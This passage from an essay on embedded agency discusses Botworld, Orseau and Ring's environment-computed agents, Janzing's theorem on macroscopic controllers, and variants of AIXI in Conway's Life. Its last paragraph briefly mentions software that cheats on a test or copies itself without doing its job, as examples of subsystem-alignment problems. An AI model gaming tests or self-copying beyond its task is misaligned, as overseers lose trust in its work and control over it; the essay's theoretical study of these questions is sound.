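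Much of the complexity in Botworld's rule provides things that a pattern in Life would have to build for itself. A robot has a ready-made boundary. Nothing can knock out half a processor or flip one bit in a register, so a robot stays whole until another one destroys it, and it arrives intact when it moves. Its sensors are also ready-made. In every step, the rule gives it a list of the robots and items in its square and what each robot just did. Inspecting another robot copies its memory without disturbing it, unlike probing a pattern in Life with a glider. The robots' actions come from a fixed list. Botworld is therefore a good place to study how agents should reason about one another, but it shows little about how a pattern could come to have a body, a sensor or an action.

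### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring remove these conveniences in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the code. In the second, that machine disappears and the environment itself computes the agent. There are no actions or observations any more, only a sequence of states π_1, π_2 and so on. The best agent is the starting state π* that maximises V(π_1) among all those of at most l bits, where

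V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

Here ρ is the environment, which gives the probability of each next state. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the importance of time t. The length limit l applies only at the start, because after that the environment determines how large the agent becomes.

Orseau and Ring use Life as an example. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. If gliders from outside can destroy the heart, the best starting square is the one that keeps it alive longest on average, which may require learning about the surroundings and reacting to them. The square need not contain any representation of the utility function. The boundary between agent and environment may also blur soon after the start, so π_t is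 just the part of the world that u scores, and it can cover the whole grid.

The control question fits this equation exactly. Let ρ be Life's rule with coin flips for the surroundings, let l be 10^40 bits, let u be 1 if the grid is close enough to a smiley face, and let all the importance fall on generation 10^60. Then V(π_1) is the probability that a corner succeeds, and the control question is whether V(π*) is at least 0.99.

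The equation doesn't specify how π* works. The heart might survive longest at the centre of a thick field of blocks, without any learning, and the best drawing machine might be the fixed replicator. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks the agent. In Flint's corner, this designer would have to compare 2^(10^40) patterns.

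Orseau and Ring say much the same about their own model. They argue that only whoever writes the starting program makes a genuine choice, because afterwards the environment just computes the result. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so even their choice follows from how the world began. This leaves open what it means for the pattern itself to choose well, which is the question behind the problem with lanes A and B.

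### A movable line and a blurred interface

AIXI's rule fixes the boundary between agent and world, and Botworld puts one around each robot. Under a physically universal rule, no boundary is privileged. Janzing gives the example of a computer that controls a laser, which changes the state of a few ions. We can call the ions the system and everything else the controller. We can also treat the computer, the laser and the ions as one system and ask what controls it. The presence of the laser is then just one possible state of that part of the world.

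Physicists have a similar freedom in quantum mechanics, where they can draw the line between a measured system and the measuring instrument, called the Heisenberg cut, in different places. Janzing and Wocjan acknowledge that moving the line doesn't end the chain of controllers, because each controller still needs another to set it up. Moving the line only shows that the description stays consistent wherever we stop.

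This way of thinking also affects which worlds an agent should expect. AIXI's prior depends only on a program's length, so it gives no extra weight to programs whose results would survive a disturbance. Janzing suggested that a physical prior should account for how hard it is to shield a calculation from its surroundings. A short program that needs 10^50 generations of perfect isolation would then be a less likely source of what the machine sees than it is under AIXI's prior.

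Moving the line is harder if the controller is known only roughly. In *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, Janzing (2018) proved that a large-scale description of the controller is not enough in a cellular automaton if it specifies only the density of each cell state in a number of large regions, within some tolerance. This holds even though people handle atoms by moving large instruments with imprecise hands.

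The proof takes two neighbouring cells, X and Y, with Y on the right. It assumes that every setting of the surroundings with the right densities flips X and leaves Y alone after t generations. It then takes a setting that meets the densities by a comfortable margin and shifts it one cell to the right. In a square region 1,000 cells wide, the shift replaces only one column in 1,000, so the density changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. The new setting still qualifies, so it should leave Y alone. But the rule is the same everywhere, so the shifted setting must flip Y just as the original flipped X, which contradicts the assumption.

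The theorem isn't a problem for Flint's designer, who sets every cell of the corner exactly. A construction arm in Life also works relative to its own machine, so if the machine and its target both shift by one cell, the arm still hits the target. Janzing agrees that relative position is probably what matters, but he found no obvious way to define the position of a large device to within one cell when its parts can vary slightly in shape. The theorem does count against any theory that describes an agent only in large-scale terms and then assumes that the agent can carry out an exact action. For example, "fire down lane 7" is a single symbol in AIXI, but a machine in Life that is one cell out of place would fire down lane 8 instead.

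### Universal AI that includes itself

Hutter returned to these problems in a 2025 paper with Wyeth on joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of what the world produces. It puts actions and percepts (observations with their rewards) into a single sequence and applies Solomonoff's method to all of it, as if one program had produced the whole sequence. This suits a grid, where a single rule actually produces both actions and percepts.

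Joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in a very simple world, where each percept repeats the last action. For certain sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the percepts it has actually received shrinks towards zero. AIXI's predictions can't fail this way, because they include the hypothesis "percepts repeat actions", which never loses weight for failing to predict the actions. In joint AIXI, every hypothesis must also predict the actions, so a correct theory of the environment can lose weight for predicting the agent badly.

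A small correction fixes much of this problem. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another symbol. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any computable, deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

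No program can generate those actions, so no pattern on a finite grid could either. A finite Life grid is also computable and deterministic, so the positive theorem applies to it. But the theorem doesn't limit how long learning can take, and the predictions require endless computation.

Other agents cause a separate difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself isn't computable even in this weak sense. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment may not be among the first one's hypotheses. Two machines in Life would avoid this problem, since each is a finite pattern that a program can describe, but they still couldn't fully simulate each other in time to act.

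Reflective AIXI lets equally powerful agents reason about one another. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. This can lead to paradoxes, as when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. The oracle then answers at random, with probabilities chosen to make its answers consistent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can compute better and better approximations to such an oracle. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation. They also discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead.

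| Model | Fixed channels | Limit on computation | Can the world damage the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | None | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes, but it predicts its own actions too | None | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes, but it can model its equals | None | No |
| Orseau and Ring's agent | No | Whatever the environment provides | Yes |

Nobody has yet combined an exact rule for learning and choosing with an agent that the world can break. The variants of AIXI still have such a rule, but nothing in the world can break them, while Orseau and Ring's agent can break but their equation doesn't provide the rule.

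### Does the grid add anything?

A sceptic could say that cellular automata only illustrate these points. The five-and-ten problem can be stated without a grid, and Wyeth and Hutter proved their theorems without one. Many of the machine's problems also come from Life in particular. Intelligent patterns can last in our universe, which Orseau and Ring attribute partly to our protective skulls, but Life has no comparable protection. A theory of agents shouldn't have to explain problems specific to Life, such as the fragility of eaters.

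The best reply is that a grid makes it hard to leave anything out. To calculate what would happen if "the agent chooses B" in Life, we have to say which cells would be different, a step we can skip on paper. Removing one boat, changing the starting corner and changing both copies of the program give different answers. The formula for AIXI hides that choice by including a variable for the action. Janzing's theorem goes further than illustration, since it uses the fact that every cell follows the same rule to rule out a kind of control that might have seemed possible.

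A grid exposes more of a theory's assumptions when its rule builds in less. Botworld exposes the assumption that only actions matter, but its rule builds in assumptions about bodies and sensors, and someone who tested theories only there might never notice them. The reply is also weaker for delegation and subsystem alignment. Ordinary software can already cheat on a test or copy itself without doing its job, and building the agent from gliders instead doesn't make either problem easier to solve.
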